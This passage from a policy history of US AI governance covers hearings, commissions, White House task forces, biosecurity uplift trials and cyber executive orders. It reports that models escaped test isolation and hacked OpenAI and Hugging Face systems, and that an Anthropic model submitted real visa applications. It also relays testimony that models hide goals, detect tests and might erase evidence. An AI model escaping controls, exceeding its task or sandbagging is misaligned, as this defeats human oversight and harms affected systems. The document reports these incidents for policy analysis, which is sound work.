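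But the bill dropped part of what Amodei had asked for. He wanted models to have to pass tests, but the bill only requires developers to take part in them and doesn't ban release if a model does badly. A company could in principle comply, get an alarming result and release the model anyway, unless Congress had since passed stricter rules.

Hawley and Blumenthal heard the testimony and later wrote the bill, so the personal connection is unusually clear, but the hearing can't explain the whole text. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already asked the same subcommittee for licensing and testing in May 2023. The bill's number came from Biden's order, and "scheming" became a common term among AI researchers mainly after the hearing. Most likely, the senators took the idea of compulsory testing from several witnesses, and their staff filled in the details from later research.

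The bill has not become law. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that, as of 30 November 2026, no federal law clearly required companies even to report an incident in which an AI system breaks out of its controls. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. All three states define critical incidents narrowly, and no breakout so far has clearly qualified.

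### The UN Security Council, July 2023

A week before Amodei testified in Washington, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI. Britain, which had the council's rotating presidency, called the meeting, and its Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. Anthropic's Jack Clark told the members that governments couldn't leave AI development to companies alone. He said nobody had good standard tests for what these systems could do, and that a model useful in biology might also help someone make a biological weapon.

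Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned of human extinction and said that people must keep control of nuclear weapons. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to halt AI at critical moments. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported creating a UN body for AI comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The council adopted no resolution. Guterres appointed an expert advisory body that October, but it is hard to credit the council meeting with this because he had announced his plans for the body earlier. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI. The panel assesses evidence and has no inspectors, so it resembles the UN's climate panel much more than its nuclear agency.

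### Kokotajlo's testimony in September 2026

By 2026 Hawley chaired a different panel, the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. On 30 September it heard from Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job at OpenAI had included forecasting AI progress. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said he had resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly.

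Kokotajlo's argument started with Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to automate AI research. He put the chance that this happens by the end of 2028 at about 50%. The humans in charge would then resemble the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on AI-written explanations to know what was going on. Today's systems sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them and hide it. If more capable ones did the same, people might not notice in time.

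He gave three reasons why detection would get harder. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in tests will soon reveal little about how they behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading its written reasoning, but that is becoming less reliable. And models are getting so good at hacking that they might be able to erase the evidence.

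Kokotajlo could also cite a serious incident, which the 2023 witnesses had lacked. OpenAI said that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Russell had wanted a kill switch for a similar event. Kokotajlo said the agents knew the hack was outside their assigned tasks and had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests beforehand. The incident supports his claim that current safeguards can fail, but it is weaker evidence that a failure would go unnoticed, because people noticed this one.

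Kokotajlo asked for much more openness, because OpenAI had let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate only one incident and spend only six days on its premises. He also asked that the government move computing power away from AI research. He said that, by recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for this research, and he suggested a share of perhaps 10%.

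Trump had signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies the day before the hearing, so the testimony can't have prompted it. Nine days after the hearing, a White House task force demanded immediate disclosure of AI incidents. This partly matches the first request, but an incident at Anthropic prompted the demand. On 26 October, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, described a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies reveal how they use AI to develop new models. The plan addresses Kokotajlo's central worry, but it comes from outside government. Nothing the task force has announced would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research.

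### Two answers to the Pentagon

In January 2017 the Pentagon received a study it had requested on AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) from JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the government on defence since 1960. JASON said that most computer scientists considered talk of existential threats "at best uninformed", and that such talk came from dire predictions about one small area of research. It advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI modest.

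The scientists took ordinary failures seriously. They warned that engineers had no good way to verify a deep neural network or explain its errors, which is a problem for anyone who wants to put one in a weapon. That warning still applies, although their forecast has held up poorly. Researchers who worry about loss of control make a similar point about much more capable systems.

The Defense Innovation Board was a standing group of technology executives and academics led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In October 2019, after more than a year of consultations that included public sessions, it proposed five ethical principles for military AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It defined a governable system as one that could detect and avoid unintended harm, and that humans or automatic safeguards could disengage or deactivate if it showed "unintended escalatory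 or other behavior".

The Pentagon adopted all five principles less than four months later, in February 2020. Its version of "governable" kept the ability to deactivate systems but removed the reference to escalation and the explicit choice between human and automatic shutdown. In 2023 the Pentagon wrote the principles into its directive on autonomous weapons, which gave officials a reason to ask about an off switch when reviewing a new system.

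The principle that engineers should build in an off switch is probably the control idea that has moved most successfully into defence policy, partly because it avoided the contested premise that an AI system might resist being shut down. A drone that picks the wrong target won't resist when its operator turns it off, but researchers such as Russell are concerned about systems capable enough to treat shutdown as an obstacle to their goals. The principle doesn't cover how to keep the switch working against such a system.

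### Commissions that Congress created

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence act of August 2018. Schmidt again served as chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. Jason Matheny was also among the 15 members. At first the commission worked largely in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that it had to hold open meetings.

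The commission's final report, published in March 2021, runs to more than 700 pages. The commission argued that America was unprepared to compete with China in AI and called for federal spending on non-military AI research to double each year, reaching $32 billion in 2026. It also asked for better testing of military AI and a clear statement that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The report gives much less space to loss of control over AI. On that subject, the commission recommended that the government monitor progress toward more general AI and whether such systems fit American goals and values.

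Much of the report's length comes from appendices of draft legislation. Congress passes a defence act every year, and a commission that supplies finished text saves its staff a lot of work. The act for 2021, which Congress passed before the final report came out, already included some of the commission's early ideas, such as having the Pentagon's AI centre report to the deputy secretary of defence and letting the Pentagon form a senior committee on emerging technology. Congress was evidently more willing to reorganize an office than to fund research on the scale proposed, and the research budget never came near $32 billion.

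The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a permanent body that must report every year. Congressional leaders from both parties appoint its 12 members. In November 2024, the first of its main recommendations called for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. Under this proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the supplies they needed its highest priority rating.

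The commission defined the technology as AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Researchers who expect such systems usually ask whether anyone could control them, but the commission treated them in its recommendation as something a country can acquire. Critics also objected that the commission had offered little evidence of a comparable Chinese programme. Congress has not created the American programme that the commission recommended. Trump compared the urgency of his Genesis Mission of November 2025 to that of the Manhattan Project, but that programme applies AI to science and doesn't aim to build general AI.

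In the defence act for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April of that year, led by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast the path toward artificial general intelligence, follow what adversaries are doing, and write a policy for adopting and governing systems more advanced than today's, including ways to keep humans in control. Its report to Congress is due at the end of January 2027.

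The law required senior officials to plan for general AI less than nine years after JASON called it a small and slow-moving field. The committee's members are all officials, so outside researchers can influence it only if someone invites them or reads their work.

Members of Congress have also written their own recommendations. A House task force on AI published 66 findings and 89 recommendations in December 2024. Many of them match the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to a hearing paper from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026). Its examples are computing power for researchers, AI lessons in schools and better AI evaluations. These ideas are popular, so the White House could have taken them from many other sources.

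### Boards that end with a change of president

In October 2023, Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI board, and the department announced its 22 members in April 2024. Thirteen were chief executives, including Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The others included civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor.

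In November 2024 the department published a framework that it had written with the board. The framework covers AI in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure, and sorts the dangers into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design or implementation. Its recommendations, all voluntary, are that developers test models for dangerous capabilities, cloud providers watch for suspicious customers, and operators keep people involved in important decisions.

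The board lasted about nine months. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, and Trump revoked the order that had called for the board. By contrast, the Pentagon's steering committee exists by statute, so a president can neglect it but would need Congress to abolish it.

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) had a firmer legal position but also changed its language. Congress created it to advise the president on subjects such as competitiveness, the workforce and accountability. In a draft report for the incoming administration, NAIAC (2025) matched these duties to four priorities from Trump's first term, one of which was the "alignment of AI with American values". The phrase uses "alignment" in its ordinary rather than technical sense, to mean that AI should fit the country's values, and officials could accept that goal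 without having heard of alignment research.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Trump named three other officials to lead it with Clayton: Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

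The choice of chair suggests that the White House sees advanced AI largely as a security matter. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. Its leaders can use the powers of their own agencies and make requests of companies. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That list doesn't mention independent AI researchers, though some work for public interest groups.

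Its first case, which Anthropic itself reported, came within days. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

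On 9 October the force responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), it called this a national security obligation and didn't mention a penalty. A week later the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency published guidance on handling incidents, but Hoefer described it as voluntary.

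The force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. This started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle the technology, which runs until 12 February 2027. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the members agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on three areas:

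- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

The first two areas resemble work that security agencies already do. The third matters most for tracing the researchers' argument, because it puts control of the models themselves on a security body's official list of risks. But it's unclear from the name what the council will study, since "control" could cover systems that evade their operators or only who has access to a model.

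Michael took on designing a system for labs to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of the accord with the companies. Participants in the meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

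Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Clayton formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises an industry-run regulator for stockbrokers. That regulator has the backing of a federal statute and can fine brokers or expel them from the business. An AI version would start without statutory backing or the power to impose such penalties. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can work but needs the government's cooperation to ensure safety and public trust.

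On 12 November the force discussed how to persuade banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble. Accounts of the result differ. EconoTimes, relaying Reuters, described a discussion of possible approaches but no new legal protection. The software company Emergent reported in a post, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, that the force had advised agencies to limit, for the next 12 months, the liability of AI companies that report incidents. The post gets the date of the meeting wrong, so the EconoTimes account is safer to rely on. The two accounts could both be right if the force gave agencies non-binding advice.

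The most concrete results came on 3 December, when the force met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Their accord had no firm dates until then. *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) listed the new deadlines.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form internal safety teams and hire external auditors |
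| 31 December 2026 | Publish a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 December 2026 | Draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum standards for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold the first meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The promise about controls responds quite directly to the incidents at Hugging Face and the State Department. However, the companies and officials had not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, according to a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting, 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). An auditor could therefore start work in January without knowing exactly what to check. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) described the accord as nonbinding, so a company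 that misses a deadline would not be breaking the law.

Unlike Biden's reporting rule, which started with a definition and a legal duty, the force assigned the work first and left the definition for later, with no legal duty. The science council had released no findings by early December.

### Do executives on boards serve their companies?

The force sent its questions about risk to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), many of whose members have a stake in the answers. Trump relaunched the council in January 2025 to promote American innovation and competitiveness, with up to 24 members, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025). The first 13 members, named in March 2026, included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang of Nvidia, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and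 the investor Marc Andreessen, according to *White House names first 13 to rebooted science council*. David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, co-chair it.

Sacks and Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied against the order on early access. The council's report on model control could lead to duties for companies that council members run.

A conflict of interest is a reason to look closely at advice, but it doesn't show that the advice is bad. One way to check for bias is to compare who sat on each body with what it recommended.

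| Body | Members from technology companies | Advice that could help such companies | Advice that could restrain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON, 2017 | Few or none; mostly academics | None obvious | Keep spending on general AI modest |
| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | Schmidt and a Google vice president, among others | Principles that make military AI work more acceptable | Traceable systems that people can shut down |
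| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Schmidt and senior figures at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | Far more research money and a shared computing resource | More testing of AI sold to the military |
| U.S.-China commission, 2024 | One adviser to the head of Palantir, a defence software company | Multiyear contracts for AI and cloud companies | None in its main AI proposal |
| Homeland Security board, 2024 | Most of the 13 chief executives among its 22 members | A voluntary framework | Tests for dangerous capabilities |

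The boards with the most executives did not give the most self-serving advice, as would be expected if executives simply steered boards toward their firms. The U.S.-China commission, which had hardly any executives, made the most generous offer to AI companies. The most dismissive view of general AI came from academics at JASON, who had no products to sell.

The 2021 commission is the critics' strongest example. It proposed a national computing resource for researchers, and four of its members worked for companies that sell cloud computing. CNBC later reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. But academics without such interests also wanted the computing resource, because few universities could afford to train large models. The commission also supported tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, but this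 is weak evidence of its independence, since the cloud companies mostly buy chips.

The executives' influence may be easier to see in what their boards left out. Neither the 2021 commission nor the Homeland Security board proposed licences for frontier models or a legal duty to stop an unsafe release. Altman had publicly asked the Senate for licences a year before he joined the Homeland Security board. That board may have left them out because the department had no power to issue them, though it could have advised the department to ask Congress. Five bodies with different mandates are too few to show whether the executives' influence or a lack of legal power explains the omissions.

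The science council's report will be a better test of the suspicion, because its recommendations on model control could cost its members' companies money. If it recommends compulsory incident reports, or audits with penalties, that would be strong evidence against the suspicion. If it recommends only voluntary measures, the result would be harder to interpret, because the administration that requested the report also prefers them.

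## The argument from hostile use: biological weapons and cyberattacks

When Dario Amodei told senators in 2023 that models might soon fill in the missing steps in making a biological weapon, he was giving part of a longer argument about hostile use. In full, it runs:

1. Models give attackers real uplift, more than they could get from a search engine or a textbook.
2. Lack of skill or knowledge is what holds attackers back, so uplift would lead to more attacks or worse ones.
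3. Testers can measure uplift before a company releases a model.
4. The state should therefore test models, and may delay the dangerous ones.

Evidence for one premise often does little to support the next. If a model answers virology questions better than a virologist, that supports the first premise, but a would-be attacker may already have the knowledge and lack a laboratory or money. Researchers apply the same argument to cyberattacks, where the evidence is different and officials have gone much further in response.

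### RAND's red-team study

RAND, whose head had already urged Congress to license advanced AI, ran an early test of the first premise. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked researchers to play attackers. Twelve teams of three people each took one of four scenarios, which ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In every scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. Each team had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

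Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, so that good logistics couldn't make up for unworkable biology. Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and no plan reached the satisfactory range.

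With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. RAND's figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, which makes the result compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than the chatbot. RAND also ran three extra teams, and one of these, whose members were skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards, produced the best plan of all fifteen. But RAND attributed the quality of the plan's biology to the team's diligent reading of published papers, and only four experts scored the plan.

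The chatbots dated from summer 2023, and one refused many detailed questions. The exercise covered only planning, not laboratory work. Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that policymakers should treat this study and a second experiment from the same period as a guide to better research, not as conclusive. Mouton and colleagues advised continued monitoring. The Biden administration did continue, and nine months later, in National Security Memorandum 25, it asked the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models for biological, chemical and cyber dangers.

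### Later tests in biology

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections against helping people make weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* called the protections a precaution, because the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons.

RAND had asked whether the evidence showed uplift, whereas Anthropic asked whether the evidence ruled it out. A small, noisy trial will usually do neither. The same data can therefore support an ordinary release or a heavily guarded one, and much of the disagreement about biology is over who bears the burden of proof.

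Better data were scarce. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists seven leading developers. Only Anthropic had reported a controlled trial with human participants, and its groups had eight to ten people each. Two larger studies followed in February 2026, and they seem at first to contradict each other.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The chatbot group also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

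*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 novices who spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that modelled the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet, though the chatbot group got further through most of the intermediate steps. In a pooled analysis, AI multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would be a hindrance, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

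Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so the difference probably lies in the tasks. Chatbots helped people a lot with questions that have written answers and much less with work that requires manual skill. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues against comparing uplift estimates across written tests, computer simulations and laboratory trials.

Companies have since tested much stronger models. Anthropic ran two human trials on Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. In the trial on virology protocols, participants with the model made less than half as many critical errors as participants with only the internet. Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds it has defined. A model crosses the first if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the second if it could replace the rare experts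 needed to develop a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had crossed the first threshold but not the second. It called the second judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Another developer reported less cause for concern. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared how well Beam and Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could help a novice, and concludes that neither offered material uplift. But the sample was very small and included a significant outlier, so it is better to withhold judgment than to declare both models harmless.

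Beam's developer was measuring marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what is already available. If every company uses its rivals' latest models as the baseline, each release can look harmless while the total help available to attackers keeps growing. Defenders of this method usually argue that withholding one model achieves little if attackers can use an equivalent.

### Is knowledge the bottleneck?

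Mouton and colleagues counted 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. They attributed the failure of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's botulinum toxin attack to poor understanding of the bacterium. That case fits the second premise better than the low total does, because the total could also mean that few groups want such weapons, or that they fail at the laboratory work even when they know what to do. Hong and colleagues' results partly support the last explanation.

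How much AI helps also depends on the attacker. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a lone attacker mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting but still has to do the physical work. An organized group can pool its members' skills and equipment to use the same information. States gain relatively less because they start with more expertise, although even a small gain could matter more for a state.

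Tests on novices can therefore miss the people who would benefit most. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counted five cases and pointed out that no law required Anthropic to act. The cases show why a company might worry about users who already have a laboratory, though they don't establish that anyone meant to build a weapon.

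The third premise is also harder to satisfy in biology than in cybersecurity. Evaluators can test hacking by building a practice network, called a cyber range, and watching whether the model breaks in. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) found no single equivalent test in biology. Nobody can safely or lawfully test a weapon from start to finish, so evaluators rely on exams, written plans and safer laboratory work. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, noted the gap between such measurements and an estimate of real-world risk. A model may also underperform in an uplift trial if it detects that it is in one.

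### The official position on biology

Biden's order accepted the first premise as a serious possibility before there was much evidence for it, and set stricter rules for models trained mainly on biological data. Trump revoked the order, but his AI Action Plan of July 2025 also warned that AI could help malicious people make dangerous pathogens. The plan's main remedy was to require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This screening applies at the physical stage, where the novices in Hong and colleagues' study mostly got stuck, and it doesn't require measuring a model's uplift.

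In May 2026, *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) suggested that the White House might be growing more aware of biological risks as well as cyber ones. But the order Trump signed three weeks later contains no biological test. In October, the Super Intelligence Force listed biology among the subjects for its science council to study. US officials may know more than the public does, because the government has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024.

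### How Mythos changed the White House's approach

Until spring 2026, the Trump administration mostly tried to remove rules on AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Then Anthropic built a model that it decided not to sell to the public.

The document describing Claude Mythos Preview came out on 7 April 2026 and was the first of its kind for a model that was not generally available, according to *Overview*, an online guide to it. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners so they could find and fix software flaws. Anthropic later said that Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own, and that it had done so almost everywhere the company tried it.

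This was much more direct evidence than anything in biology. A flaw that a model finds in real software is the same flaw an attacker would use, so nobody has to guess whether success in the test would apply to real attacks. The second premise still needs some support, because states and criminal gangs already employ good hackers. But they don't have enough of them, and a model that works alone can do the work of additional hackers for very little money.

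The following month the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, would run the tests. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the agreements a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. It also said that CAISI's previous director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had reportedly lost the job after four days.

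The order doesn't mention Mythos, but the circumstantial evidence that Mythos caused the change is strong. Officials had heard warnings about AI-assisted hacking for years, and they acted within weeks once a model could do it. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing before the order, presumed that cyber risk was the reason and noted a recent run of meetings between senior White House staff and the heads of AI companies.

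### The order of 2 June

The Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up the following system:

- Agencies develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities and set a threshold.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models cross it and so become "covered frontier models".
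- A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their systems early.

The order therefore accepts the first and third premises for cyberattacks, and part of the fourth. The state tests models only if their developers choose to take part. The order rules out using this part of it to create a mandatory licence or pre-clearance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasted this cooperation with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's analysis, warned developers that a voluntary scheme could still become a standard of care, the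 level of caution that courts expect of a responsible company.

The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so crossing Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons would not by itself make a model a covered frontier model.

A head start helps defenders only if they use it. Frazier and Rozenshtein reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had lost about a third of its staff, roughly 1,000 people, to budget cuts and planned to hire a little over 300. The order calls for CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which may struggle to fix their software within a month even with good advice.

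Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the signed text was nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May. Industry lobbying may have delayed the signing, but it can't have changed much of the wording after that date. The cut from 90 days to 30 probably came before the leak.

### The export-control episode

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed the order, the Commerce Department invoked export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, presumably Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It reversed the decision on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the episode and adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

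The department acted seven weeks before the 1 August deadline for the classified benchmark, which was meant to provide an agreed way to judge a model. It could act because the order's promise about licensing did not affect older powers such as export controls. In effect, the action was closer to Stuart Russell's 2023 proposal for forced withdrawals than to the voluntary access in the order.

Because of the episode, Anthropic went 19 days without its best products. A developer in that position needs to know what would satisfy the government, and it can't learn that from a secret test that doesn't yet exist. But officials have a reason to keep a compulsory power in reserve, because a voluntary system gives them little leverage over a company that declines to cooperate.

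That June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about frontier AI and cyberattacks in a joint statement. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the statement said, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, technology companies predicted in an open letter that attackers would use AI for more frequent and more complicated attacks, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The companies also said that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

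### The framework that stayed private

On 4 August the White House showed the voluntary framework to leading AI companies and decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together its contents from sources and other reports. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk. One source said it does not clearly define either condition.

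There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because if the government published its test questions, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which skills officials fear most. But that case doesn't obviously extend to the general definitions or the names of the trusted partners. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the rules can't protect the public if only technology companies know them. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight, wanted the work moved out of the security agencies altogether. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the result could be more arbitrary than Biden's rules and said it amounted to licensing.

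Smaller companies complained that only a handful of firms were involved, and that those taking part may be able to sell their models as approved by the government. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, seemed to fall outside the framework and didn't know whether they could submit a model. Exclusion would spare them the burden of a review, but customers might prefer a model that has been through one.

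The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials. Formally including them would achieve little, since Chinese developers have no obvious reason to give the NSA early access. CAISI can still test such models after release, as it did with one from DeepSeek, but by then anyone could have downloaded a copy.

The timing of the review is another weakness. The government reportedly asked for models that were almost ready for launch. An unreleased model took part in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and a review just before launch would come too late to prevent such an incident. However, the framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, which would reduce the danger in that period.

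### The cryptography disclosures

The year's clearest example of companies measuring a danger before release is in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before publishing and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

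Anthropic's published results show how quickly this ability grew. In July the company described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a standard cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. On 30 November it announced a theoretical attack, also impractical, on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. The weaknesses in the joint statement were discovered separately and concern cryptography in use now.

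The government spoke about the discoveries three days before the companies did. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the faster move, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto).

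The two official messages can both be true, although they sounded inconsistent because the NSA's own notice referred to "a significant threat". An adversary can store encrypted messages today and read them once it has the means, so an agency that protects secrets for decades has to act long before ordinary users are in danger. The messages still confused security experts, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described the statements of 5 December as a coordinated attempt by the companies and the administration to calm people down.

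The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objected that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails was becoming private to two companies and the officials they consult. Outsiders can't check the assurance that there is no immediate threat. The NSA also has mixed interests. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could gain from learning about a weakness before anyone else.

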